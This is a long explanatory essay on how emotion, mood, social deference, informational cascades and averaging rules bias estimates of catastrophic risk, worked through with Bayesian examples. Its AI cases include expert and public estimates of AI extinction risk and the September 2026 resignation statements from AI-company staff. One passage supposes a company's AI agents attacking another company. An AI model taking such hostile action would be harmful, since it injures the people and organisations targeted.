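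Nearly everyone's estimates were far too high, so even angry people were inaccurate. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that participants saw a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them within a year, but put the risk to the "average American" at 48%. In a representative sample, participants' average risk should match the average American's, so the two figures can't both be right. The attacks of 2001 had killed about 1 in 100,000 Americans. An emotion that lowers estimates makes them more accurate if they were too high and less accurate if they were too low, whether or not it improves anyone's reasoning.

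A large replication supports only part of the theory. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three experiments from 2001 with 780 Americans. They measured how fearful, angry and happy people usually are, and asked how likely various events were to happen to them. Overall, more fearful people were more pessimistic. Angrier people were also slightly more pessimistic (a correlation of −0.15 with optimism), since angry people also tend to be fearful. After statistical adjustment for fear and happiness, angrier people were more optimistic.

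For bad events such as a heart attack or a stolen car, which are more relevant to catastrophes, Lu and colleagues found that both fear and anger were associated with pessimism, even after the adjustment. They did not repeat the fourth experiment, which induced the emotions, so the evidence that anger causes lower estimates comes mainly from the original work and the terrorism study. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) combined new experiments with a meta-analysis and found that anger affects men's and women's risk-taking differently.

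Someone who reads that one company's AI agents have attacked another company may be frightened of the agents and angry with the first company. Fear has probably raised their estimate of the risk, and they shouldn't assume that anger has lowered it again.

### Liking a technology

People who consider a technology very beneficial usually consider it less risky. Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed in 2000 that both judgments come from one overall feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the *affect heuristic*. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. When the information changed people's judgment of one, their judgment of the other tended to move in the opposite direction.

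Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who rated each technology on a ten-point scale before and after reading:

| What participants read | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit down 1.01 points |
| The risk is low | Benefit up 0.74 points |
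| The benefit is high | Risk down 0.62 points |
| The benefit is low | Risk down 0.14 points |

Three of the four results match the prediction, but the fourth does not show the predicted rise in perceived risk. Changes in the two judgments had correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 in the replication's two samples, compared with −0.74 in the original. These correlations are large, but each comes from only 12 group results, and the typical change was a point or less.

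The experiment also doesn't show that feelings are responsible. Efendic and colleagues note that people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The role of mood was also unclear, because the opposition between risk and benefit was somewhat stronger among participants in a pleasant mood, whereas earlier experiments had strengthened it by putting people in a bad mood.

Someone who enjoys using AI may lower their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe for that reason alone. A technology's benefits can be evidence about its risks, but greater benefits often suggest higher risk. If AI is extremely useful, companies will deploy it faster and governments will find it harder to stop.

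A related claim is that strong feelings make people insensitive to probability, so that a 1% chance of something dreadful feels much like a 10% chance. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee supported this claim in 2001 with a study in which people chose between money and more emotional prizes, such as a kiss from a film star. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, which failed and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. The claim may still be true of terrifying outcomes, but this experiment is no longer good evidence for it.

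### Good news and bad news

Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported in 2011 that people change their beliefs more in response to good news than bad. They asked 19 volunteers to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as car theft or Parkinson's disease, told them the average person's chance, and later asked for new estimates. The volunteers changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had first guessed, which was good news, than when it was higher. If this held for catastrophes, people would generally raise their estimates too little in response to alarming evidence.

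Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the pattern is a statistical artefact. Suppose a volunteer thinks the average person has a 40% chance of some illness and puts their own chance at 20% because they live healthily. They then learn that the average is 30%. The experimenters would count this as bad news, since 30% is above 20%. But it is good news for the volunteer, because the illness is rarer than they had thought. If their healthy habits change the odds by the same factor as before, they should lower their estimate to about 14%. The experimenters would therefore record a rational person as ignoring bad news.

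Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, compared people's updates with Bayesian ones, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests that still showed the bias. Researchers don't agree enough to justify a standard correction, so a forecaster shouldn't raise an estimate of catastrophe merely because people are said to be optimistic.

### Too little feeling

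Feelings often fail to grow with the size of a harm, which Slovic calls *psychic numbing*. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 refugees more highly if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. Other evidence is weaker. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave more to one named child than to a cause described with statistics, but a 2023 replication with about 1,000 participants found no such difference.

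Numbing makes people misjudge how bad an event would be, so by itself it should not change their estimate of the event's probability. It distorts that estimate if they infer from their own calm that nothing terrible is likely.

Carlsmith found the argument for AI risk strong, but the risk didn't feel real to him. He pictured charred cities when he thought of nuclear war, and sores and hazmat suits when he thought of engineered diseases, but he could imagine almost nothing for AI. When he asked someone at his research institute how to picture AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". Someone who ranked the three dangers by how frightening they felt would put AI last because they had no picture of it. In her talk *Will AI end everything?*, Grace points out that abstraction is a property of people's minds and not of the danger, since even the Second World War was abstract in 1935.

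At first Carlsmith treated the gap between his explicit reasoning and his gut feeling as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks a gut feeling can catch errors that explicit reasoning misses, but he now gives it less weight on this subject. For example, few people have a gut feeling that they will die, but the lack of that feeling isn't evidence that they won't.

He also noticed that he had gut reactions to news he already expected. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a computer simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such characters were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. A colleague suggested the name "noticing your non-confusion" for the skill of recognising when an event fits what you already believed. Someone who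 feels shocked by an event they had confidently predicted should update only a little.

Familiarity can make a risk seem smaller. Carlsmith suspects that feared milestones sometimes seem harmless when they arrive because the person is still in the same apartment, wearing the same socks. Their calm might mean the milestone was less dangerous than they had expected, or only that it now feels normal.

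Among people who think AI might soon wipe out humanity, some report months of low mood and others a calm they can't justify. For some, the fear comes and goes, like the vertigo a person feels on a high glass bridge when they look down. Ideally, their estimate of the risk stays the same whether or not they feel afraid, because the fear can change when the risk hasn't.

### Avoiding the subject

People can also protect themselves from alarming feelings by not looking into a danger. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that part of him had resisted thinking about the question because he feared it would bring moral duties he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he believed that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent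 it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

A rational person expects reading to leave their estimate unchanged on average, so choosing not to read doesn't in itself bias the estimate. Gowers had a motive to avoid reading if he saw any chance that it would alarm him.

Avoiding information biases an estimate when the avoidance is selective. Niklas Karlsson, Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found in 2009 that investors check their portfolios less often when markets fall. A person who similarly skips AI news in bad months will read mostly good news, and will underestimate the risk if they treat it as complete. Stopping halfway through an argument has a similar effect. Gowers says that until recently he relied on the objections that occur to people when they first consider AI risk, so he had not accounted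 for the well-known replies.

After he agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety, he decided he had to think harder about the subject. He then read a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing for alarm, within 24 hours.

### When a mood is evidence

A feeling of dread is an observation like any other, so it should raise a risk estimate only if it is more likely to occur when the danger is real. Some feelings meet this condition. Suppose an experienced engineer feels uneasy on 60% of the days when a reactor has a hidden fault and on 10% of the other days. The unease has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it should raise the estimated probability of a fault from 1% to 5.7%, even if the engineer can't say what prompted it.

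The engineer's unease is informative because years of inspections have shown which feelings were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough and people get the feedback they need to learn from it. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. A feeling about a smaller matter, such as whether a company's account of an accident is honest, is more likely to be useful evidence.

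Most moods have too many causes besides the risk itself to be informative about it. Somebody might feel a growing sense of doom about AI in January after reading frightening essays, but the days are also dark, they tend to be anxious, and their funding runs out in March. They would probably feel much the same if AI were safe. If the essays contained good arguments, those arguments should change their estimate of the risk, but also counting the resulting gloom would use the same evidence twice.

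Suppose this person says 20% on good days and 40% on bad days, with no difference in the news. The odds are 1 to 4 on a good day and 2 to 3 on a bad one, so a bad day multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A fairly strong piece of evidence would justify an update that large, but the person has no new evidence. If good and bad moods distort the estimate equally, the person can average the two estimates in log odds by multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. This gives odds of about 0.41, or a probability of 29%.

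This average is right only if good and bad moods distort the estimate by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the person thinks clearly on good days and is just frightened on bad ones, 20% is the better estimate, but if they avoid thinking about the problem on good days, 40% is better. Giving more weight to the more common mood doesn't solve this, because how often someone feels cheerful doesn't affect whether cheerfulness makes them accurate.

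Grace's suggestion that people hold only part of the evidence in mind at once leads to a different calculation. The person may be remembering real reasons for worry on bad days and real reasons for comfort on good ones. They should then combine the reasons, and the result depends on what they would have said with neither set in mind. If the two sets are independent, both can be applied to that starting estimate:

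| Estimate with neither set of reasons in mind | On good days | On bad days | With both sets in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 29% | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 14% |

In the first row, even the good-day reasons raise the estimate, from 10% to 20%, so adding the bad-day reasons takes it above either day's figure. In the last row, even the bad-day reasons lower the estimate. Averaging the two days' figures would give 29% in all three cases, which is badly wrong in two of them.

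Listing the reasons for the estimate each day helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the lists are the same and only the numbers differ, mood is probably responsible, and averaging the numbers is sensible. If the lists differ, the person should make a new estimate from the combined list.

### Learning that one was upset

Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning *higher-order evidence*. David Christensen (2010) gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The lack of sleep has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, but it still seems the doctor should become less confident in the diagnosis, even if the reasoning behind it was flawless.

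A forecaster who was upset is in a similar position. Suppose they read a report while distressed, decide that it has a likelihood ratio of 4, and raise their estimate from 5% to 17%. Later they judge there was a 50% chance that the report was uninformative and distress made them misread it. On Christensen's view, they should then lower their estimate to about 11%, the average of 17% and 5%, even if they had read the report correctly.

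Other philosophers doubt that evidence about a forecaster's mood should always change the estimate. If the forecaster read the report correctly, it supports 17%, and facts about their mood don't change what it supports. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) argues that it is very hard to state a general rule under which doubts about one's reasoning override the results of good reasoning. A person could misapply any such rule, and could also have misleading evidence about whether they had applied it correctly.

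The case for some correction seems stronger for estimates of catastrophe than for a doctor's diagnosis, which may follow from the symptoms by steps that somebody can check. A judgment that a report is four times as probable in futures with a catastrophe as in those without one is largely intuitive, and mood can easily affect it. Both sides can agree that the forecaster should reread the report when calm, since that would replace a guess about the forecaster's reliability with a better assessment of the evidence.

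Correcting for distress can go too far, though. Alarming news upsets people, so a rule of discounting conclusions reached while upset would discount alarming news in particular. Suppose the report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the forecaster judged it correctly. If they divided their odds by 2.7 because the report also upset them, they would end at 7.3% instead of 17%. They should remove only the part of the change that they would not have made while calm.

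### Checks for mood

The simplest check is to record each estimate with its date, its reasons and a note about mood, before looking at the previous figure. Memory is less reliable than a written record. When Baruch Fischhoff, Lerner and colleagues returned to part of the terrorism study's sample a year later, people remembered their earlier estimates as closer to their current ones than they had been. Clips that induced fear or anger also changed people's judgments of how large past risks had been. In Medical News Today (2005), Fischhoff recommends consulting historical records when judging past decisions.

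Johnson and Tversky's result suggests a second check, estimating an unrelated danger at the same time. Suppose someone's odds for a huge volcanic eruption this century are usually steady, but double on a day when the person also puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 40%. The person has learned nothing new about volcanoes, so mood has probably doubled both odds. Halving the odds of AI catastrophe lowers the estimate from 40% to 25%. Given DeSteno's findings, the comparison works best with a danger that arouses a similar emotion.

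Naming the likely source of a mood before making an estimate may also help. Schwarz and Clore did this for their interviewees by asking about the weather. Summarizing Lerner and Keltner's early work, the Stanford Center on Longevity notes that making people aware of how they are judging a risk can reduce the influence of emotion. The weather study has replicated only weakly, which is a reason not to rely on this method alone.

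After a large change in an estimate, a person can convert the change into a likelihood ratio and look for evidence of that strength. The essay *My AI vibes are shifting* lists considerations behind a fall in the writer's estimate from 5% to 1%, which divides the odds by about 5.2. A commenter couldn't see why those considerations added up to such a drop. If nobody can point to evidence that strong, the old estimate was wrong or the new one reflects a feeling.

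A person should apply these checks on good days as often as on bad ones, or all the corrections will point the same way.

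## How much other people's estimates should count

Most people cannot check the arguments about engineered pathogens or advanced AI themselves, so their estimates depend heavily on what others think. Another person's estimate is evidence like any other, so its weight depends on its likelihood ratio.

If a virologist publicly warns about 60% of dangerous experiments and 10% of safe ones, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 6, enough to raise a 5% estimate of danger to 24%. If a second virologist warns about 95% of dangerous experiments and 90% of safe ones, a warning raises the same estimate only to 5.3%. Silence from the second virologist would be more informative than a warning, and would lower the 5% estimate to 2.6%.

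A further warning counts in full only if it has a separate basis. If two virologists as reliable as the first examined different data and both raised the alarm, the estimate should rise from 5% to 65%, but if one of them simply trusted the other, it should rise only to 24%.

A warning should count for less if the speaker may have had another reason to give it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first virologist needs public alarm to win a grant and would have given the warning whether or not the experiment was dangerous. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to about 1.5, and the estimate rises only to 7%. This suspicion weakens the warning but is no reason to think the experiment is safe.

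### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they have the same evidence on a question and are equally good at assessing it. Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been right equally often in the past. He thinks that, until they check, each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

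Elga defends the *equal weight view*. Suppose that, before working on a question, you think you have a 50% chance of being the one who is right if you and another person disagree. That estimate should still be 50% after you disagree, however convincing your own reasoning seems. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could count every disagreement as evidence in your favour and conclude that you are the better judge without checking any answers.

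Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, argues that the original evidence still counts after peers disagree. Suppose a pessimist at 20% and an optimist at 2% are peers, and their shared evidence in fact supports 2%. If they split the difference, both end at 11%, so the optimist, who read the evidence correctly, moves as far as the pessimist, who didn't. They would also end at 11% if the evidence supported 20%. Kelly thinks people should take account of both the original evidence and the disagreement, so the optimist should move less than halfway.

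Kelly seems right that one person's mistake shouldn't cancel another's good reasoning. But the advice is hard to follow, because the pessimist feels just as sure that they read the evidence correctly. Kelly also accepts that the verdicts of many independent judges can outweigh one's own reading. If two people can't tell which of them made the mistake, comparing their reasons will help them more than choosing between these theories.

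Disagreements about catastrophe rarely involve clear peers, people who are equally likely to be right. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither considered the other a peer to begin with. People who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about how fast the technology will improve and how companies will behave. These wider disagreements can excuse someone from meeting an opponent halfway, but they could also excuse them from listening to any critic. A fairer test is to compare what each person predicted about AI a few years ago with what happened.

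### Experts who were already worried

Most people who work full time on a catastrophic risk think it is serious, partly because people who think otherwise usually do something else. Suppose 30% of students would find the argument for some danger convincing if it is sound, and 20% would if it isn't. The convinced students take jobs in the field and the others work elsewhere. Learning that a randomly chosen student was convinced would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the argument being sound. Learning that a member of the field is convinced has a ratio of about 1, because nearly all of them are, whether or not the argument is sound.

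Arguments go through a similar selection. People who join the field spend years improving the case for concern and answering objections, while people who quickly reject it usually don't write down their reasons. A newcomer then compares a polished case with improvised objections. This would happen whether or not the danger was real, so it makes the experts' agreement less informative without showing that they are wrong. Changes of mind that go against social pressure are better evidence, such as when a specialist becomes less worried after years of study or an established sceptic becomes more worried.

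Surveys add a further selection effect. Steinert and Ruggeri studied who agrees to take part in expert surveys and found that people whose research is closest to the topic are the most likely to respond, while highly cited scholars and women are less likely to. In a survey about extinction, the people closest to the topic know more about it, but they also include those who chose it because it worried them.

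Expertise may also help less than people expect. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments. This claim is too sweeping for fields such as weather forecasting, where experts quickly find out whether they were right, but it is more plausible for human extinction. Shendruk quotes a large survey of AI researchers whose organisers warned that such experts don't appear to be accurate forecasters across the questions in the survey.

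Interconnects, a newsletter by an AI researcher outside the leading companies, acknowledges that many AI insiders bet on the technology early and have repeatedly been right about its progress. But the writer thinks they overestimate how far AI can speed up its own development, and that life inside the companies distorts their judgment. Their record is a good reason to trust them on what the next models will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether those models will kill everyone, because none of their successful predictions were about that.

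Some experts have a financial interest in making a risk seem high or low. Their statements are weaker evidence if that interest would have led them to say the same thing whatever they knew, and stronger evidence if they go against it. For example, a reactor owner's admission of a serious fault is more convincing than the same claim from a rival energy company.

### Copying that adds no information

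In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how people can rationally copy one another until their statements contain no new information. They called this an *informational cascade*.

Suppose ten researchers take turns saying publicly whether a new technology is dangerous. At the start, "dangerous" and "safe" are equally likely. Each researcher has a private impression that is right two times in three. They hear the earlier answers, but not the impressions behind them. A researcher who finds the evidence evenly balanced reports their own impression.

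| Researcher | Own impression | Odds of danger from earlier answers | Odds including own impression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Alarming | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 2nd | Alarming | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 3rd | Reassuring | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Dangerous |
| 4th to 10th | Reassuring | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | Dangerous |

The first two answers favour danger by 4 to 1, and the third researcher's reassuring impression only halves those odds to 2 to 1. The third researcher therefore answers "dangerous", and would have done so with an alarming impression too. The fourth researcher can learn nothing from that answer and so is in the same position, as is everyone who follows.

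All ten people behave rationally, but their shared conclusion is badly wrong. If they had described their impressions, eight reassuring and two alarming, the combined evidence would have favoured safety by 64 to 1. An outsider who treats the ten answers as independent will think they favour danger by about 1,000 to 1, when they favour it by only 4 to 1. With impressions of this quality, a cascade settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, however many people speak. A majority vote among 100 people who answered separately would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

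The researchers lose information because they can give only two answers. If they could state a probability, the third would say 67% after a reassuring impression and 89% after an alarming one, so listeners could tell which impression the third had formed. Giving reasons would work even better. A cascade is also fragile. A published test that favoured safety by 10 to 1 should overturn the ten researchers' unanimous opinion, because only two impressions support that opinion.

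People can also agree because they all saw the same thing. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared signal to the cascade model, such as an AI system's label rating a news story as true or false. If the label is at least as accurate as one person's impression, even the first person should follow it. No one's judgment then reveals their private impression, so the crowd's agreement adds no information beyond the label. In data from an experiment on news stories, however, the average user gave the label less weight than their own impression, but as much as the judgments of three to six earlier users. Only a minority relied on the label enough to start a cascade at once.

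In debates about AI, a widely read report such as the Hugging Face investigation can play the part of the label.

### Deference, status and loyalty

People in a cascade copy others because they think the others know something, but people also go along with a group for social reasons. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people who judged alone almost never did. They conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when the researchers paid participants for correct answers.

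In a 2015 study, Lisa Knoll and colleagues asked 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London to rate the risk of everyday activities, showed them ratings that supposedly came from other people, and then asked them to rate the activities again. Every age group moved towards the other ratings, and children moved the most. The researchers had made those ratings up, but the visitors didn't know that, and it is reasonable to learn from what others think. The experiment therefore shows that other people's views influence judgments of risk, but not how much of that influence was irrational.

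Anonymity helps to separate deference from conformity, because someone who has learned from an expert will give the new estimate as readily on an anonymous form as in front of colleagues. A person who says 20% among worried friends but writes 2% on the form is protecting their standing. Another check is to imagine that the same claim, with the same reasons, came from an equally knowledgeable but unknown person. If the estimate would then have moved much less, the speaker's status caused part of the change.

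Group loyalty can also affect which experts people believe. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Events alone don't explain this gap, since both groups lived through the same ones. They may have heard different reports or trusted different speakers, but some people on each side are probably also adopting the view that suits their group.

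Social pressure can push people towards alarm or towards calm. Interconnects describes a "religious energy" among staff at the leading AI companies. But Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words in public to sound sensible and admit their fear in private. If both are right, insiders face pressure to be worried among colleagues and calm in public. An outsider who knows this should trust each kind of statement less, but has no obvious reason to adjust the estimate up or down.

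*A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2022 essay, appeared after Yudkowsky published an extremely pessimistic post about AI. The essay advises readers to work out their own expectations before reacting to the alarm of people they respect. It also warns against assuming a consensus, since people who disagreed with Yudkowsky might not have posted lately. One reader replied that, as a layperson, they could only judge which experts to trust. Another said they distrusted the feeling of being convinced, because the right blogs could probably persuade them that hyperinflation or animal suffering deserved their whole career.

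A third commenter suggested looking at the range of expert opinion. Yudkowsky was an outlier even among specialists in AI safety, so his extreme pessimism would not make any reasonable average of their views extremely pessimistic. If nine specialists put the risk at 10% and the tenth moves from 50% to 95%, their average rises only from 14% to 18.5%. The commenter thought the much larger shift among the essay's readers came mostly from Yudkowsky's cultural influence.

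### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon's post received more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

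Reporters soon mixed up the two dates. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's words but not Hubinger's. Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) attributed Hubinger's date to Coxon. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) had no date. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but then described the claim as a chance of more than 10% "by 2030".

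Moving the date of a 10% estimate from ten years away to the end of 2030 more than doubles the implied yearly risk. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% risk by the end of 2030 is about 22% over ten years.

Other reports left out different parts of the claim. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a phrase that would also describe a chance of one in a billion. Hubinger had said that he thought the risk from existing models was low and that he worried about rapid advances and self-improvement. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) included this, but the first Axios story did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, corrected the misreading that Coxon had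 called the companies' safety work fake. Coxon had complained that it was inadequate under the pressure to compete.

Comparing estimates can also mislead when they cover different outcomes or time periods. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Nolan calls the 10% close to Hubinger's number. But the survey had no deadline and counted outcomes short of extinction, while Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years, so his estimate is considerably more pessimistic.

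Such changes are normal when people pass on news of a risk. In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had chains of ten people tell one another about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people altered them to fit what they already thought of the risk. Checking the original statement before updating on it is therefore worthwhile, and in this case it takes a minute.

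Many people had never heard that AI developers worried about extinction. If such a person started at 5% and judged Hubinger's statement three times as probable in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't, they should have moved to about 14%. A better-informed reader had much less reason to raise their estimate. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Someone who was already 90% sure that Anthropic's head of alignment science held a view like this could rationally have moved from 5% to at most 5.6% (5% divided by 0.9).

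Hubinger's remark that there was no plan may have been news to more people than his 10% estimate was. He is also well placed to know whether there was a plan, whereas Hinton, according to Scribner, calls all probabilities like the 10% a gut feeling. A reader who had assumed that Anthropic had a workable plan should have updated on the remark even if the 10% was no surprise.

Coxon's resignation adds little evidence by itself. Nolan notes that several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings. Suppose 1,000 employees each have a 0.3% chance of resigning publicly in a given year if the danger is small, and a 0.6% chance if it is large. The probability that at least one resigns is 95% in the first case and 99.8% in the second, so news of one resignation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

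The statements were also not independent. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, were both replying to Coxon, and all three had worked at the same company and seen much of the same evidence. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may know more about unreleased models, but Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most worried about safety, so worried people may also be more likely to join early and be promoted. The 110 million views are not evidence of danger. Interconnects suggests that this warning spread when earlier ones had not because a year of AI breakthroughs and incidents had made people more receptive.

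Critics suspected a marketing campaign because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing", but she also said she would plead with investors not to put money into such a company. If many investors reacted that way, the statements would cost Anthropic money. Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had less to gain from a high share price than people who stayed. His departure is good evidence that he was sincere, as Interconnects also says, though a sincere person can still be wrong. The marketing theory is plausible enough to weaken the evidence somewhat, but it can't explain everything the three of them said.

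### Two ways to average

A person who has decided how much to trust someone else still needs a rule for combining the two estimates, which statisticians call *pooling*. Robins's model gave him 42.22%, the median superforecaster gave 0.88%, and he chose a 60% weight for the superforecasters. He then took an ordinary weighted average, or *linear pool*:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%

Robins mentions that he could have adjusted his estimate logarithmically. In a *log-odds pool*, one averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as raising each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplying. The superforecasters' odds are about 0.0089 and Robins's are about 0.73:

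0.0089^0.6 × 0.73^0.4 ≈ 0.052

Odds of 0.052 correspond to a probability of 4.9%. The two rules use the same opinions and weights, but one answer is three and a half times the other.

Linear pooling is correct if exactly one of the two estimates is the right one to adopt and there is a 60% chance that it is the superforecasters'. The law of total probability then gives 17.4%. Linear pooling also ensures that if several people divide their estimates among separate causes of catastrophe, the pooled figures for the causes add up to the pooled total, which log-odds pooling does not guarantee.

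Log-odds pooling makes more sense if both estimates are imperfect readings of the same evidence, each too high or too low by some unknown factor, because averaging the log odds lets errors in opposite directions cancel. It also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. If Robins and the superforecasters all accept a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, the log-odds pool rises from 4.9% to 17% in either order. Linear pooling at fixed weights gives 32% if they update first and 46% if they pool first.

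The conflict in the linear case disappears if the weights are updated too. Robins's model made the finding more probable than the superforecasters' estimate did, so the finding is also evidence for his model. If the finding had an 80% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 20% chance otherwise, the weight on his model should rise from 40% to about 60%, and both orders then give 46%.

The rules also react very differently to small probabilities. The median superforecaster's estimates refer to AI killing at least 10% of humanity, and were 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. With Robins's weights, these figures and an invented one a hundred times lower than the first give:

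| Superforecasters' estimate | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0088% (invented) | 16.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.88% (by 2050) | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 2.4% (by 2100) | 18.3% | 8.7% |

Under the linear rule, Robins's estimate can never fall below 16.9%, however confident the superforecasters are that nothing will happen. Under the log-odds rule, a single person who says 0% forces the pooled estimate to 0%. Someone who pools log odds therefore has to be sure that the very small estimates were carefully considered.

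The linear rule seems to suit Robins's situation better. His odds are about 80 times the superforecasters' odds, which makes the two estimates look more like different views of the future than the same view with small errors. But he wrote that their estimate strongly suggests something is wrong with his model, so a 40% chance that the model is right may be too high. His question also differed slightly from theirs, since he allows "doom" to include a permanent dictatorship that kills few people, and no pooling rule can correct for that difference.

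Both rules fail when people have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 5%, and each learns of a different, independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each updates to 17%, so either kind of average is also 17%. Someone who knew both findings would multiply the original odds by 16 and reach 46%. People with different evidence should therefore exchange it, and use averaging for disagreements about evidence they share.

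An estimate that already includes other people's views can also cause double counting. The superforecasters' 0.88% already has a 60% weight in Robins's 17.42%, so a reader who averages the two figures equally gets 9.2% and gives the superforecasters a total weight of 80%. Readers can avoid this by using the 42.22% from Robins's own model, which he also publishes. People who give only one number could say whether it already takes account of other people's views.

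## What happened when forecasters debated and revised their estimates

People who exchange evidence and arguments about a risk should usually move closer to agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they do in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, though *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers.

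### The 2022 tournament

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), most of the experts worked in universities, research labs or think tanks, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. It had four stages and lasted about four months. Participants first made forecasts alone. Experts then debated online with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, before the two were combined in mixed groups. Participants revised their forecasts throughout.

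Nobody can yet pay people for being right about 2100. The organisers therefore tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted accurately what other participants would forecast. The median estimates for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
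| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

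### Why so few people moved

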